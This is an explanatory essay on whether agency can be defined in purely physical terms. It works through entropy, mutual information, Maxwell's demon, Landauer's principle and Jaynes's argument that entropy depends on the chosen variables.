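# Can agency be defined in physical terms without reference to an observer?

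## What would an observer-free definition of agency have to do?

An agent is, roughly, a system that steers what happens around it toward some goal. Biologists, philosophers, economists and computer scientists use the word for things as different as bacteria, people and robots, but they have no agreed definition of it. The concept isn't needed in physics. The same equations cover the atoms in a person and the atoms in the surrounding air, and nothing in the equations marks some of those atoms as part of something that acts. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, a doctoral thesis (Biehl, 2017), compares a volume of space that contains a human with one that does not. The same laws hold in both volumes, yet the two clearly differ, and it is still an open question what the difference is.

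A rule stated in purely physical terms might settle which parts of the world are agents. Or someone may first have to choose how to divide the world, which variables to track and what counts as a goal, in which case the answer depends partly on those choices.

Suppose a very large sealed box contains a rock, a refrigerator, a thermostat that switches a heater, a hurricane, and a bacterium in a pool with some sugar in it. We are given a file that records the position and velocity of every particle in the box at every moment, along with the laws of motion. We need the laws because many definitions of agency depend on what would have happened under different conditions, and the record contains only what did happen. Nothing in the file is labeled. Could anyone write a rule that takes only this file and identifies the agents?

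These five are useful test cases because each has some of the features people associate with agency. The rock keeps its shape for years, though only because very little happens in it. The refrigerator keeps its interior cold in a warm kitchen, for its owner's benefit. The thermostat responds to what it measures. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared it with a rolling rock and looked for a principle that would separate them, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from that puzzle. Nobody built the hurricane, and energy flowing from warm ocean to cold air keeps it going. The bacterium swims toward food and dies if it finds none.

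Some rule will always pick out the desired systems, for instance "return whatever has a flagellum". A serious candidate has to use general physical quantities, apply to all five cases in the same way, and classify the easy ones sensibly, which presumably means that the bacterium is an agent and the rock is not. There is no agreed answer for the thermostat. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) surveys the field and finds some definitions that equate agency with self-maintenance and others that extend it to thermostats, while its own requires deliberation with a model of the world. That definitions differ does not by itself make agency observer-dependent. Astronomers can redefine "planet" without making any orbit depend on astronomers. Similarly, two definitions of agency could classify the thermostat differently even if anyone could compute each answer from the file.

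### States, entropy and information

Most proposals rely on a small set of ideas from statistical physics and information theory. A *subsystem* is a part of the box given by some of its variables, such as the positions and velocities of the bacterium's molecules. A *partition* divides the whole box into subsystems, often a candidate agent and its environment. The mathematics also allows subsystems that don't correspond to a single object, such as the left half of the rock together with a cubic metre of hurricane.

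A row of ten coins can show 1,024 different sequences of heads and tails, and each complete sequence is a *microstate*. A *coarse-graining* discards some of this detail, for example by keeping only the number of heads. All the sequences with the same number of heads then form one *macrostate*. Macrostates can differ greatly in size, since only one sequence has ten heads while 252 have five.

*Entropy* measures this size. In Ludwig Boltzmann's formula, $S = k \ln W$, $W$ is the number of microstates in the macrostate and $k$ is a constant that converts the result into the units of heat and temperature. Without the constant, and with logarithms to base two, the answer comes out in bits: zero for ten heads, about eight for five heads. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined a similar quantity for any probability distribution:

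$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. *Thinking Quantum* (2018), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a loaded coin that lands on one side a third of the time. Its entropy is about 0.92 bits, because the result is a little easier to guess. When all $W$ possibilities are equally likely, Shannon's formula reduces to $\log_2 W$, the logarithm of the number of possibilities, as in Boltzmann's formula.

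Boltzmann's entropy requires a coarse-graining and Shannon's requires a probability distribution, and a microstate alone supplies neither. The physicist Carlo Rovelli (2013) gives the example of a gas in *Relative information at the foundation of physics*. A list of every molecule's position and velocity does not yet define an entropy, because entropy is a function of chosen variables such as volume, total energy and pressure. The choice of variables can change the entropy greatly, as a sequence of ten coins that strictly alternates heads and tails shows. Grouping sequences by their number of heads puts this one in the largest macrostate, with five heads and an entropy of about eight bits. Grouping them by how often neighbouring coins differ puts it in a macrostate with two members and an entropy of one bit.

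*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

The mutual information between two systems is zero when they are independent. In Rovelli's simplest case, two systems have two states each, but a past interaction has ruled out two of the four possible combinations. The state of either system now reveals the state of the other, so each has one bit of information about its partner. A working thermostat is related to the room in this way, because the position of its switch indicates whether the air is warm. But mutual information is symmetric, so the room has as much information about the thermostat as the thermostat has about the room. Mutual information alone therefore cannot identify which of the two is the agent.

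Under the *second law* of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system practically never falls. This is mostly because a system moving among its microstates almost always passes from smaller macrostates into larger ones, and the largest, called equilibrium, fills most of the space of possible microstates. The law constrains only the total entropy, so one part of the system can still lose entropy. As Robertson and Prunkl (2023) point out in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, a gas compressed at constant temperature loses entropy, while the surrounding heat bath gains at least as much. A refrigerator similarly cools its interior while warming the kitchen. Such a *local entropy reduction* can also use existing correlations between two systems. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary device that uses information about individual molecules to lower a gas's entropy, works on this principle.

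### Three conditions for a minimal agent

None of these quantities defines agency. The best-known attempt to say what a definition must capture is *Defining Agency* (2009), by the cognitive scientists Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. They object that most earlier definitions use words like "sensing", "action" and "goal" without explaining them, and they propose three conditions for agency.

One condition, which Barandiaran and colleagues call individuality, is that the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. An observer can group a table, a lamp and a computer together as "the workplace", but no process in the office holds that group together. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore want systems that draw their own boundaries. Their criterion is a network of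 processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the network. The model case is a living cell's metabolism, which makes and repairs the cell's membrane.

Interactional asymmetry, their name for being a source of activity, turns out to be harder to pin down. Barandiaran and colleagues consider defining it by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and still acts. Statistical influence fares no better, because a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it look nearly the same for most of the way down. They settle on modulation. With $A$ for the state of the candidate agent and $E$ for that of its environment, their scheme is

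$$\frac{dA}{dt} = F_Q(A,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(A,E), \qquad \Delta p = M_T(A)$$

The equations for $A$ and $E$ treat both sides alike, and $Q$ stands for all the conditions that shape their interaction. The last equation introduces an asymmetry because it has the agent change a subset $p$ of those conditions during some interval $T$. For example, a diver uses leg muscles to go from standing on rock to free fall. This describes divers well, but in the complete file of the box the cliff edge is just more particles with positions and velocities. The distinction between a variable and a background condition appears only after some coarse-graining. Barandiaran and colleagues address part of this worry by arguing that some constraints cannot be rewritten as ordinary variables, which may be true at the level of divers and cliffs without being true of the microstate.

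The definition would also have to account for norms, the standards by which an action can succeed or fail. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from a well-defined individual and from that individual's own muscles, but nobody counts them as actions because they have no such standard. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that universal laws alone do not yield norms, since a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity, and that an observer's opinion about how a system ought to behave is no substitute. They derive norms from precariousness. A cell has to keep certain reactions going or it stops existing, so some conditions are good or bad for the cell itself.

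A bacterium that swims toward nutrients meets all three conditions. A gas in a container does not meet the individuality condition, because the container sets the gas's limits. Under this definition, a system can also be an agent in one interaction but not in another, so a cell that takes in water by passive osmosis is not acting, even when the water benefits it.

Of the other examples in the box, the rock seems to fail at once, since its parts hold together without depending on each other's continued activity. Barandiaran and colleagues say that clocks and robots are units largely because of the use someone has for them, and this would seem to apply to the refrigerator and the thermostat too. The hurricane is harder to classify. Its winds, evaporation and low central pressure sustain one another, which looks a lot like the required network, but it may merely undergo its exchange with the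 ocean rather than regulate it.

Others have questioned whether the three conditions are physical enough. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, object that the account still refers to notions like action and normative parameters, and so is not fully naturalised. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), Simon McGregor complained in 2016 that the definition is phenomenological and hard to turn into mathematics. Abel and colleagues go further and argue that every condition of this kind is relative to a prior choice. The conditions nevertheless remain the usual starting point for listing what a definition should deliver. Biehl builds on them, as do Abel and colleagues.

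### What "depends on an observer" can mean

Someone who says that agency depends on an observer could have at least three different claims in mind.

One claim is that agency depends on what some mind knows, believes or cares about. The corresponding claim about entropy has a well-known problem. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) argues that heat flows from hot to cold whether or not anyone has beliefs about it, and that different people's beliefs can conflict while the heat flows only one way. A similar argument applies to bacteria, which swam toward food long before there were any biologists. So the swimming doesn't need a witness, but someone could accept this and still say that "agency" is only a label we find useful for it.

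A different claim is that agency depends on a choice of description, such as a partition or a set of variables. This doesn't require a mind, since a computer could run through the descriptions one by one. Robertson and Prunkl draw a comparison with special relativity, where "observers" are just reference frames, or ways of splitting spacetime into space and time. The time between two events differs from frame to frame, but everyone agrees on it once the frame is specified. They conclude, about thermodynamics, that something can be relative without being subjective. Likewise, "the bacterium is an agent relative to this partition and these variables" could be a plain fact. Even so, the file would not yield a list of agents unless a partition was supplied. Relativity also has exact rules for translating between frames, and a theory of agency would have to establish its own.

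The remaining claim is that agency depends on how another physical system couples to the one described. The "observer" in this sense can be a thermometer. Rovelli (2015), in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, argues that the variables relevant to thermodynamics are the ones through which a system interacts with something else. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the average energy of the air and does not respond to the paths of individual molecules, so the physics of the strip determines the coarse-graining. *E. coli* is an even better example. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, the cell senses only a single concentration that rises and falls over time, with no spatial layout. A biologist watching the cell sees it move through a gradient in space.

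This last kind of dependence is attractive for an observer-free definition because it replaces a choice of variables with a physical fact. However, a coupling is always between two things, so the partition has to be in place first.

The refrigerator shows how the three claims differ. It moves heat regardless of what anyone knows. Whether it lowers entropy depends on the description, because the chilled interior loses entropy while the kitchen and appliance together gain it. Its goal, if it has one, seems to depend on its owner's interest in cold milk. In *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026) also find the contrast between subjective and objective too coarse for thermodynamics. They distinguish epistemic, relational and means-relative concepts, the last being relative to the operations available. Their division overlaps with the one above but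 doesn't match it exactly.

### The choices a definition must fix or derive

Someone has to choose a partition, a set of variables, a timescale, a probability distribution and a standard of success before any of the existing proposals can be applied to the box. A definition can settle each choice with a single convention for all cases, or derive it from the dynamics. Either way, no observer has to decide case by case, though a fixed convention still needs to be justified.

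The largest gap is the partition into agent and environment. Even a hundred particles can be split this way in about $10^{30}$ ways. According to *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of simulated agents, a more fundamental account than its own would need a way to determine which elements make up the agent. The same problem arises in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), as the question of how to obtain a candidate system from a causally closed universe. The boundary also has to follow the agent through time. The bacterium constantly takes in and expels molecules, so a fixed list of particles cannot define it. Biehl notes that methods that pick out structures moment by moment must then match them up across moments, and usually fail when similar structures collide. Even a method that solved both problems would find only entities, and these include non-agents such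 as soap bubbles, which are entities by Biehl's criterion.

Choosing variables raises the same problem as the coins. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) reports debate over coarse-graining because Boltzmann entropy is so sensitive to how one groups the microstates. A natural distinction between micro and macro would help, but *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) finds it far from evident that classical mechanics contains one.

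Timescales matter because nothing looks like an agent over all of them. Over a microsecond the bacterium only jiggles, and within a thousand years it is gone. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, discuss rocks over a year and hurricanes over an hour. For humans, they suggest any timescale from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, to about 100 years.

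The need for a probability distribution is easier to overlook. The file records one history, in which the bacterium was in one place and the sugar in another. Mutual information between their positions is defined only relative to a probability distribution, which a single history does not provide. Counting frequencies over time, or over many similar bacteria in similar pools, could provide one, but then something has to determine which cases are similar.

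The definition also needs a standard of success. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use a *viability function*, which measures how far a system still exists at a given time, and they choose the negative of the system's Shannon entropy. The rock would score highly on persistence alone, so they count only the persistence that a system owes to its information about its surroundings. They describe the partition, the timescale and the initial distribution as "subjective" choices of the scientist, but suggest that one could instead search for the values that maximise this useful information. Such a search would derive those three choices from the dynamics, but someone would still have to choose the viability function and the measure to maximise beforehand.

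## How does Maxwell's demon lower entropy, and what does it cost?

Maxwell's demon is an early example from physics of a subsystem that senses its surroundings and acts on them. James Clerk Maxwell described it in a letter to Peter Guthrie Tait in December 1867. Two containers of gas, a hot one (A) and a cold one (B), share a wall with a small hole that a tiny being can open or close with a weightless slide. Temperature measures the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but individual speeds vary, so some molecules in A are slower than the average in B. The being lets those through to B, and lets unusually fast molecules through from B to A. Each container ends up with as many molecules as before, but the hot gas is hotter and the cold gas colder. Maxwell credits the result to "the intelligence of a very observant and neat-fingered being" (quoted in Parrondo, 2023, *Thermodynamics of Information*).

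Lord Kelvin later called the being a "demon". Its sorting puts the two gases in a much smaller macrostate, and a heat engine could then run on the temperature difference. No single step breaks the laws of mechanics, and Maxwell concluded that the second law holds only on average.

A simpler demon lets molecules cross only from left to right, which builds up a pressure difference. The physicist Marian Smoluchowski explained why a spring-loaded flap doesn't do the same job. A flap light enough for one molecule to push open is also light enough for its own thermal motion to shake it open, and then molecules leak back. A passive filter at the same temperature as the gas therefore fails. The demon seems to do better because it measures and then acts on the result.

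### Szilard's one-molecule engine

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule. A box of volume $V$ holds the molecule, and the walls act as a heat bath at temperature $T$, so every bounce gives the molecule a new random speed. The demon then goes through a cycle:

1. It slides a thin partition into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule on the left or the right with equal probability.
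2. It measures which side the molecule is on and stores the answer in a memory.
3. It attaches a weight to the partition, on the side that the answer calls for, so that the partition can serve as a piston.
4. The molecule's impacts push the piston slowly toward the empty end and lift the weight. The molecule loses energy to the piston and takes the same amount back from the walls as heat.
5. It removes the piston, which leaves the molecule free in the whole box again.

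If the one-molecule gas obeys the ideal gas law, its pressure at volume $V'$ is $kT/V'$, and the work done in the expansion is

$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{V'}\,dV' = kT \ln 2$$

At 300 K this is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The demon can repeat the cycle, and each round seems to turn heat from a single bath into work with no other change, which Kelvin's form of the second law forbids. The demon does not supply the energy. According to *Information Thermodynamics* (2011), the engine needs only information from the demon.

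### A ledger for the cycle

The list of changes above leaves out the memory. Suppose that it is a physical device with two states, that it starts in a known blank state, and that the measurement copies the molecule's side into it. Let $G$ be the side of the box that the molecule is on and $M$ the state of the memory. Rearranging the formula for mutual information gives their joint entropy:

$$H(G,M) = H(G) + H(M) - I(G;M)$$

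The entropy accounting must also include the heat bath, which gains one bit when it absorbs heat $kT \ln 2$ and loses one bit when it gives up that much. The weight contributes no entropy because only its height changes.

In Szilard's version, feedback and expansion happen together, because the stored answer determines where the weight goes. We can separate them by leaving the weight in a fixed place and rotating the box half a turn whenever the stored answer is "right". The molecule is then always on the left, so the same arrangement of piston and weight works every time.

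| State after | H(G) | H(M) | I(G;M) | H(G,M) | Change in heat bath | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting the partition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Measurement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feedback | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expansion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Erasure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Measurement raises the memory's entropy to one bit, since the memory could now be in either of two states. The joint entropy of the memory and the gas stays at one bit, because the memory always matches the molecule's position. Feedback then lowers the gas's entropy from one bit to zero without releasing any heat. Someone who tracked only the gas would see its entropy disappear, but the memory still has one bit. The memory is no longer correlated with the gas, since the molecule is on the left whatever the memory reads.

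During the expansion the gas regains its bit of entropy, the bath loses one, and the weight rises. Leaving out the memory, the only net effect is that heat has become work. But the memory still holds a record that is no longer useful, and it must be blank before the next measurement. Resetting it transfers the bit to the bath as heat and takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of work, which is all that the expansion yielded, so the weight ends up no higher than it began.

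All of these entries assume a fifty-fifty distribution over the two sides. In any single run the molecule is simply on one of them.

### Why erasure has a price

This entropy accounting depends on the claim that resetting the memory must heat the bath. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued for this in 1961, and his colleague Charles Bennett explains the reasoning in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*. Some of a computer's physical variables encode its logical state, and many others do not. The laws of motion never take two different complete microstates to the same microstate, but resetting a bit takes two logical states to one, so the difference between them has to survive among the other variables, in the machine or its surroundings. Landauer's principle is that these other variables gain at least as much entropy as the logical state loses.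 Resetting a random bit at temperature $T$ therefore takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of work, which ends up as heat.

A memory built like Szilard's box can be reset by removing the partition, letting the molecule wander, and slowly pushing it into the left half with a piston. The compression takes work $kT \ln 2$. Leaving the molecule alone when it is already on the left would take less work, but a procedure that treats the two cases differently needs a record of which case it is in, and that record would also need erasing.

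Experimenters have tested the principle with a microscopic bead that can rest in either of two positions. As de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves (2025), in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, describe it, a tilting force drove the bead into one chosen position, and the heat averaged over more than 600 cycles stayed above the bound. The bound itself is lower for unreliable erasure. With a success rate $r$ it becomes

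$$Q(r) = kT\,[\ln 2 + r \ln r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)]$$

so a reset that works nine times in ten can cost as little as 53% of $kT \ln 2$.

Before physicists focused on erasure, the physicist Léon Brillouin argued in the 1950s that measurement produces the entropy that offsets what the demon removes. His demon finds molecules with a torch, and each photon needs enough energy to stand out from the thermal glow inside the box, so every sighting produces more entropy than the demon can remove by using the trapdoor. Bennett replied that this argument applies to measuring with light, not to measurement in general. Copying a bit into a blank memory doesn't merge distinct states and can be undone, so there is no minimum amount of entropy it must produce. According to de Oliveira Junior and colleagues, Penrose had identified erasure as the crucial step about a decade before Bennett.

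Brillouin was partly right, though, because the work may be required at measurement rather than at reset, depending on the memory's initial state. Suppose the memory starts in a random state. The gas and memory then have two bits of entropy between them. A measurement that makes them agree leaves only one, so the bath must gain one bit during the measurement. After the expansion the memory is random again, so it doesn't need to be reset. Parrondo derives the general rule that the total work for measurement and resetting is at least the value of the mutual information, however the design divides that work.

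### Earman and Norton's dilemma

The first part of *Exorcist XIV* (1998), by the philosophers John Earman and John Norton, traces this history from Maxwell to Szilard. The second part (1999) presents a dilemma for everyone who uses information to explain why the demon fails. Either the demon and the gas together form an ordinary thermal system, to which the second law applies, or they don't.

If the second law applies to the demon as well as the gas, the total entropy cannot fall, whatever the demon does. This follows from the law alone, so describing the demon's measurements or memory at best helps us picture why it fails. Earman and Norton call this the "sound" horn of their dilemma, and they put both Brillouin and Landauer on it. They point out that Brillouin's "information" is a new name for a certain quantity of entropy, and that his argument works equally well without the name. The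 argument for Landauer's principle relies on the second law to show that compressing the memory's states must heat the surroundings.

On the other, "profound" horn of the dilemma, the combined system may violate the second law. Defending the law then requires a new principle about the entropy produced by storing or processing information. That principle needs its own justification, and Earman and Norton find none in the literature. They also doubt that such a principle could protect the law. Entropy does fall in some model systems with velocity-dependent forces. These forces don't fit the standard Hamiltonian form of mechanics and may not exist in nature, but nothing in the models stores or processes information, so it is hard to see how a principle about information would apply to them.

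Earman and Norton also tried to build a counterexample to Bennett's account. Their demon runs one subprogram if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. The second subprogram ends by switching the memory from R to L. Since the memory is certain to read R at that point, the switch is reversible and should dissipate no heat. It returns the memory to its initial state without erasing an unknown bit. If measurement also dissipates no heat, the demon lowers total entropy. Bennett replied that both subprograms return to the same first instruction, so two different histories merge there, and merging them dissipates as much heat as an explicit erasure. His reply seems to me to explain why the counterexample fails, but it doesn't address the dilemma.

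Bennett calls the dilemma the objection of greatest merit and accepts that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. He still defends the principle because it explains what goes wrong with the demon, which people want to know and which "it would violate the second law" doesn't tell them. The principle also corrects a mistake made by physicists as good as John von Neumann and Brillouin, who believed that every measurement unavoidably generates entropy. Robertson (2021), in *The demons haunting thermodynamics*, likewise credits the principle with explaining why laboratory demons, such as one that a Tokyo group built in 2010, never violate the second law.

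Norton has since raised a different objection. *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (Norton 2025) argues that the usual accounts leave out the largest source of entropy, which is the need to overcome thermal noise. A molecular process can always run backwards by chance. If it creates entropy $\Delta S$, the odds that it is complete rather than undone are $e^{\Delta S/k}$ to one. Creating only $k \ln 2$ gives odds of two to one, too low for reliable erasure. Odds of twenty to one take about $3k$, more than four times as much. The bead experiments don't refute this, since they measure the heat given off by the bead and leave out the equipment that drives it.

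Norton also denies that uncertainty about a memory's state adds to its thermodynamic entropy. If he is right, the memory's bit doesn't count toward the total entropy. His analysis still yields a minimum of $k \ln 2$ for resetting a symmetric memory, provided that one procedure handles both states and leaves no trace of the old one in the surroundings. Both accounts therefore give the same minimum in Szilard's case but explain it differently. When one state is much likelier than the other, the information-theoretic minimum drops, while Norton's stays the same.

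### What the newer theory adds

Since the 1990s physicists have extended thermodynamics to small, fluctuating systems far from equilibrium, a field called stochastic thermodynamics. Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda used it in 2008 to work out how much a demon can gain from a given amount of information. The ledger contains the core of the argument. While the demon uses its information, the memory stays fixed, so the second law for gas, memory and bath together reads

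$$\Delta H(G) - \Delta I(G;M) + \Delta H_{\text{bath}} \geq 0$$

If the gas ends as it began and all of the correlation is gone, then $\Delta H(G) = 0$ and $\Delta I = -I$. The bath can therefore lose at most $I$ bits, and the work extracted satisfies

$$W \leq kT \ln 2 \times I(G;M)$$

with $I$ in bits. Szilard's engine reaches this limit with one bit. A demon that misreads the molecule's position one time in ten has only 0.53 bits, and can extract at most about $1.5 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per cycle.

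In *Second law, entropy production, and reversibility in thermodynamics of information*, Sagawa (2017) concludes, unlike Bennett, that measurement and feedback each obey the second law once mutual information is included in the total entropy. Erasure is therefore needed only to return the memory to its initial state, not to make up for an earlier violation.

This doesn't really escape the dilemma, since it takes the sound horn. The derivations assume a heat bath in equilibrium and dynamics that yield the second law for the whole system. *Experimental Realizations of Information Engines* (2025) makes the same point by describing the thermodynamics of these engines as a special case of non-equilibrium thermodynamics. Wallace (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*. He argues that microscopic physics prevents any cycle from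 turning heat from a single bath into work, even for an agent with complete microscopic control.

Earman and Norton therefore seem to be right that information is not what protects the second law. But the Sagawa–Ueda bound limits how far the entropy of one part of a system can fall, which the second law for the whole system does not specify. The bound is therefore more useful for a question about agents, which are parts of larger systems. It requires a probability distribution, however, and Parrondo, Horowitz and Sagawa note in *Thermodynamics of information* (2015) that this requirement raises doubts about whether the second law itself is objective.

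### Three ways to lower a subsystem's entropy

In a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, Daniel C applies the same reasoning to optimization, meaning any process that brings a subsystem from many possible starting configurations into a few target ones. A builder arranging scattered bricks is one example. Reversible laws cannot take many microstates of the whole world to fewer, so a decrease in the bricks' entropy must be offset by an increase elsewhere.

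Divide the world into an agent $A$, the subsystem $X$ that it works on, and the remaining environment $E$. Then

$$H(X,A,E) = H(X) + H(A) + H(E) - C$$

where $C$ measures all the correlation among the three. If the total cannot fall, a drop in $H(X)$ requires a rise in $H(E)$, a rise in $H(A)$, or a drop in $C$. These correspond to Daniel C's three types of optimization, and real processes can mix them.

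The first type releases waste heat into the environment. A refrigerator works this way, and so does the erasure step in Szilard's cycle, where the memory is the subsystem that loses entropy.

In the second type, the agent's memory absorbs the entropy. In the ledger, measurement and feedback together take the gas from one bit to zero and the memory from zero to one. Daniel C explains why the memory has to fill up. If a demon has moved all the molecules to the right, a given molecule may have started there or come through the door. The gas looks the same in either case, so the demon's memory must hold the record of which happened.

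This makes blank memory a kind of fuel, though a weak one. At 300 K, a demon with an empty gigabyte (eight billion bits) could extract about $2.3 \times 10^{-11}$ joules before it had to erase anything, enough to lift a one-microgram speck of dust about two millimetres.

The third type uses correlation that already exists. The feedback step alone is an example, since the gas loses one bit of entropy while the entropy of the memory and the bath stays the same. Entropy does not have to rise elsewhere, but the agent can use the correlation only once. Whether a process counts as the second type or the third can depend on whether the accounting starts before the demon measures, when its memory has yet to fill, or afterwards, when the correlation already exists.

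### What the demon offers a definition of agency

Maxwell's demon shows that sensing and acting can be described in physical terms, without reference to a mind or intention. Sensing is a change in the demon's memory that creates a correlation with the gas, and acting is a change in the gas that uses up that correlation. These steps distinguish the memory from the gas, which mutual information alone can't do because it is symmetric.

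However, someone must specify which variables are the gas, which are the memory and which are the bath before the entropy changes can be added up. Even Szilard's simple engine can be divided in more than one way, and *Capturing the Demon in Szilard's Engine* (2025) treats the piston itself as the demon.

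## Is entropy itself relative to an observer?

Maxwell's demon lowers the entropy of a gas, so one could try to define agents as the parts of the world that lower entropy around them. This definition would avoid reference to an observer only if changes in entropy did not depend on the observer. If two people can both describe a gas correctly and still disagree about whether its entropy fell, they can also disagree about whether anything near it was an agent.

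In *The Gibbs Paradox*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (1992) argued that two experimenters who control different quantities can correctly assign different entropies to the same gas, even with every atom in the same place and moving the same way. An experimenter specifies the state of a gas with seldom more than four quantities, such as temperature, pressure and volume. Entropy measures the size of a macrostate, and a different list of quantities puts the same microstate in a different macrostate. Energy does not depend on the list, because the microstate alone determines it.

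Jaynes gave a laboratory example in 1965. Experiments that vary the temperature and pressure of a Rochelle salt crystal yield a different entropy function from experiments that vary its temperature, strain and electric polarization. The crystal's entropy therefore has no value until someone specifies the variables. Jaynes called entropy "anthropomorphic" for this reason, and McGlynn (2025) thinks physicists have largely forgotten the argument.

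The entropy of an isolated system can rise only if its definition leaves out some detail of the microstate. If we defined the true entropy as the one that uses every variable, each macrostate would contain a single microstate, and Boltzmann's formula would give zero whatever the crystal does. Defining entropy from a probability distribution over microstates gives a number above zero, but Wallace notes that without coarse-graining, the dynamics conserve that number exactly.

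### Separating air into two gases

Air is about 21% oxygen and 79% nitrogen, if we ignore the argon. Take one mole of it, which fills about 24 litres at room temperature, and compare it with the same gases after separation, with the oxygen in 21% of the volume and the nitrogen in the rest, at the same temperature and pressure. For $n$ moles of gas of which a fraction $f$ is of one kind, the two states differ in entropy by

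$$\Delta S = -nR\,[f \ln f + (1-f)\ln(1-f)]$$

where $R$ is the gas constant, 8.314 J/K per mole. With $f = 0.21$ this comes to 4.3 J/K. It is Shannon's formula in different units, and works out at 0.74 bits per molecule, the entropy of a loaded coin that lands heads 21% of the time. Separating the gases at 298 K therefore takes at least 1.27 kJ of work, enough to lift a kilogram about 130 metres.

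If we instead describe the air as a single gas, with a temperature, a pressure, a volume and a total number of molecules, all four are the same before and after the separation, so the entropy is too. A machine that separates air has therefore lowered the entropy of the gas by 4.3 J/K if we distinguish the air's components, but under the single-gas description it has turned work into heat and left the gas as it was.

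The 4.3 J/K makes a practical difference to anyone with the right equipment. If the gases start out separated, a piston that lets nitrogen through but stops oxygen can extract up to 0.81 kJ of work as the oxygen expands into the whole volume. A second piston that stops only nitrogen can extract the remaining 0.46 kJ. Removing the wall and letting the gases mix yields no work.

Jaynes imagines two kinds of argon that differ only in that one dissolves in "Whifnium", an undiscovered element. Until Whifnium is discovered, chemists assign no entropy change to mixing the two kinds, and every prediction they can test comes out right. Afterwards, someone with pistons that let only one kind through can draw heat from the surroundings and turn it into work while the gases mix. To a chemist who doesn't know about the two kinds, this looks like a violation of the second law, because the argon ends in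 the state it started in and heat from a single bath has become work with no other change. Jaynes concludes that the law forbids only decreases of entropy that someone could produce reproducibly by manipulating the variables used to define the system's state.

The story also explains why the entropy of mixing doesn't depend on how much two gases differ, a puzzle J. Willard Gibbs noticed in the 1870s. The entropy has the same value for any two different gases and is zero for identical ones. Jaynes argues that "undoing the mixing" means different things in the two cases. Each kind of molecule has to go back to its own side if the gases are different, but putting the wall back is enough if they are identical, even though most of the molecules are not where they began.

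### One motion, two entropies

The two descriptions of air disagree about whether entropy fell or stayed the same. In an example from Rovelli, entropy rises under one description and falls under the other. Balls bounce around in a box with an imaginary line down the middle. If we paint every ball in the right half yellow at the start and track only the average position of the yellow balls, entropy rises, because they begin on the right and end up spread through the box. If we instead wait until the end of the same motion, paint every ball in the left half red, and track the average position of the red balls, entropy falls, because they began spread through the box and finished together on the left.

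For example, suppose there are twenty balls, with ten in each half at both the start and the end, and we count only which half each colored ball is in. The arithmetic is then the same as for ten coins. If the yellow balls end up split about evenly, their entropy rises from zero to about eight bits, while the red balls' entropy falls from about eight bits to zero.

With enough balls, this works for almost any motion. One can nearly always find variables for which entropy fell, so a definition of agents as whatever lowers entropy would count almost anything as an agent unless it excluded variables like the position of the red balls.

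Rovelli answers the obvious objection, that somebody chose the red balls in hindsight, by replacing the paint with a force. He adds many tiny balls, one for each possible subset of the large ones, and each tiny ball is attracted only to the average position of its own subset. One of them is therefore coupled to exactly the yellow balls and another to exactly the red ones, whether or not anyone knows which tiny balls these are. The entropy of the same box increases relative to one of these two and decreases relative to the other. Rovelli conjectures from this that the low entropy of our universe's past might come from the way we are coupled to the universe, much as the sky appears to rotate at night because the Earth rotates.

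The philosopher David Albert objected that nature has only a few fundamental interactions, not a separate one for every subset of particles. Rovelli replied that a few interactions can still open innumerable channels. Electromagnetism is one interaction, but human eyes pick out three variables from an enormous variety of light waves, and a radio picks out a single band. These examples show that couplings are selective, but not that anything in nature is coupled to an arbitrary list of molecules and to no others, which the red-ball example requires. Real filters and sense organs select by properties such as location, charge and chemical kind.

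### Couplings instead of knowledge

Rovelli also gives the main reply to the claim that entropy is anthropomorphic, which is that a physical coupling selects the variables that define the entropy. The metal strip in a thermostat selects a variable in the same way. If a box of air has one ordinary piston, the outside world interacts with the air only through its total volume, and the entropy that treats air as one gas describes the interaction correctly. If the box has two pistons, one with a filter that passes oxygen and the other with a filter that passes nitrogen, the outside world can push on each gas separately, and the relevant entropy includes the 4.3 J/K.

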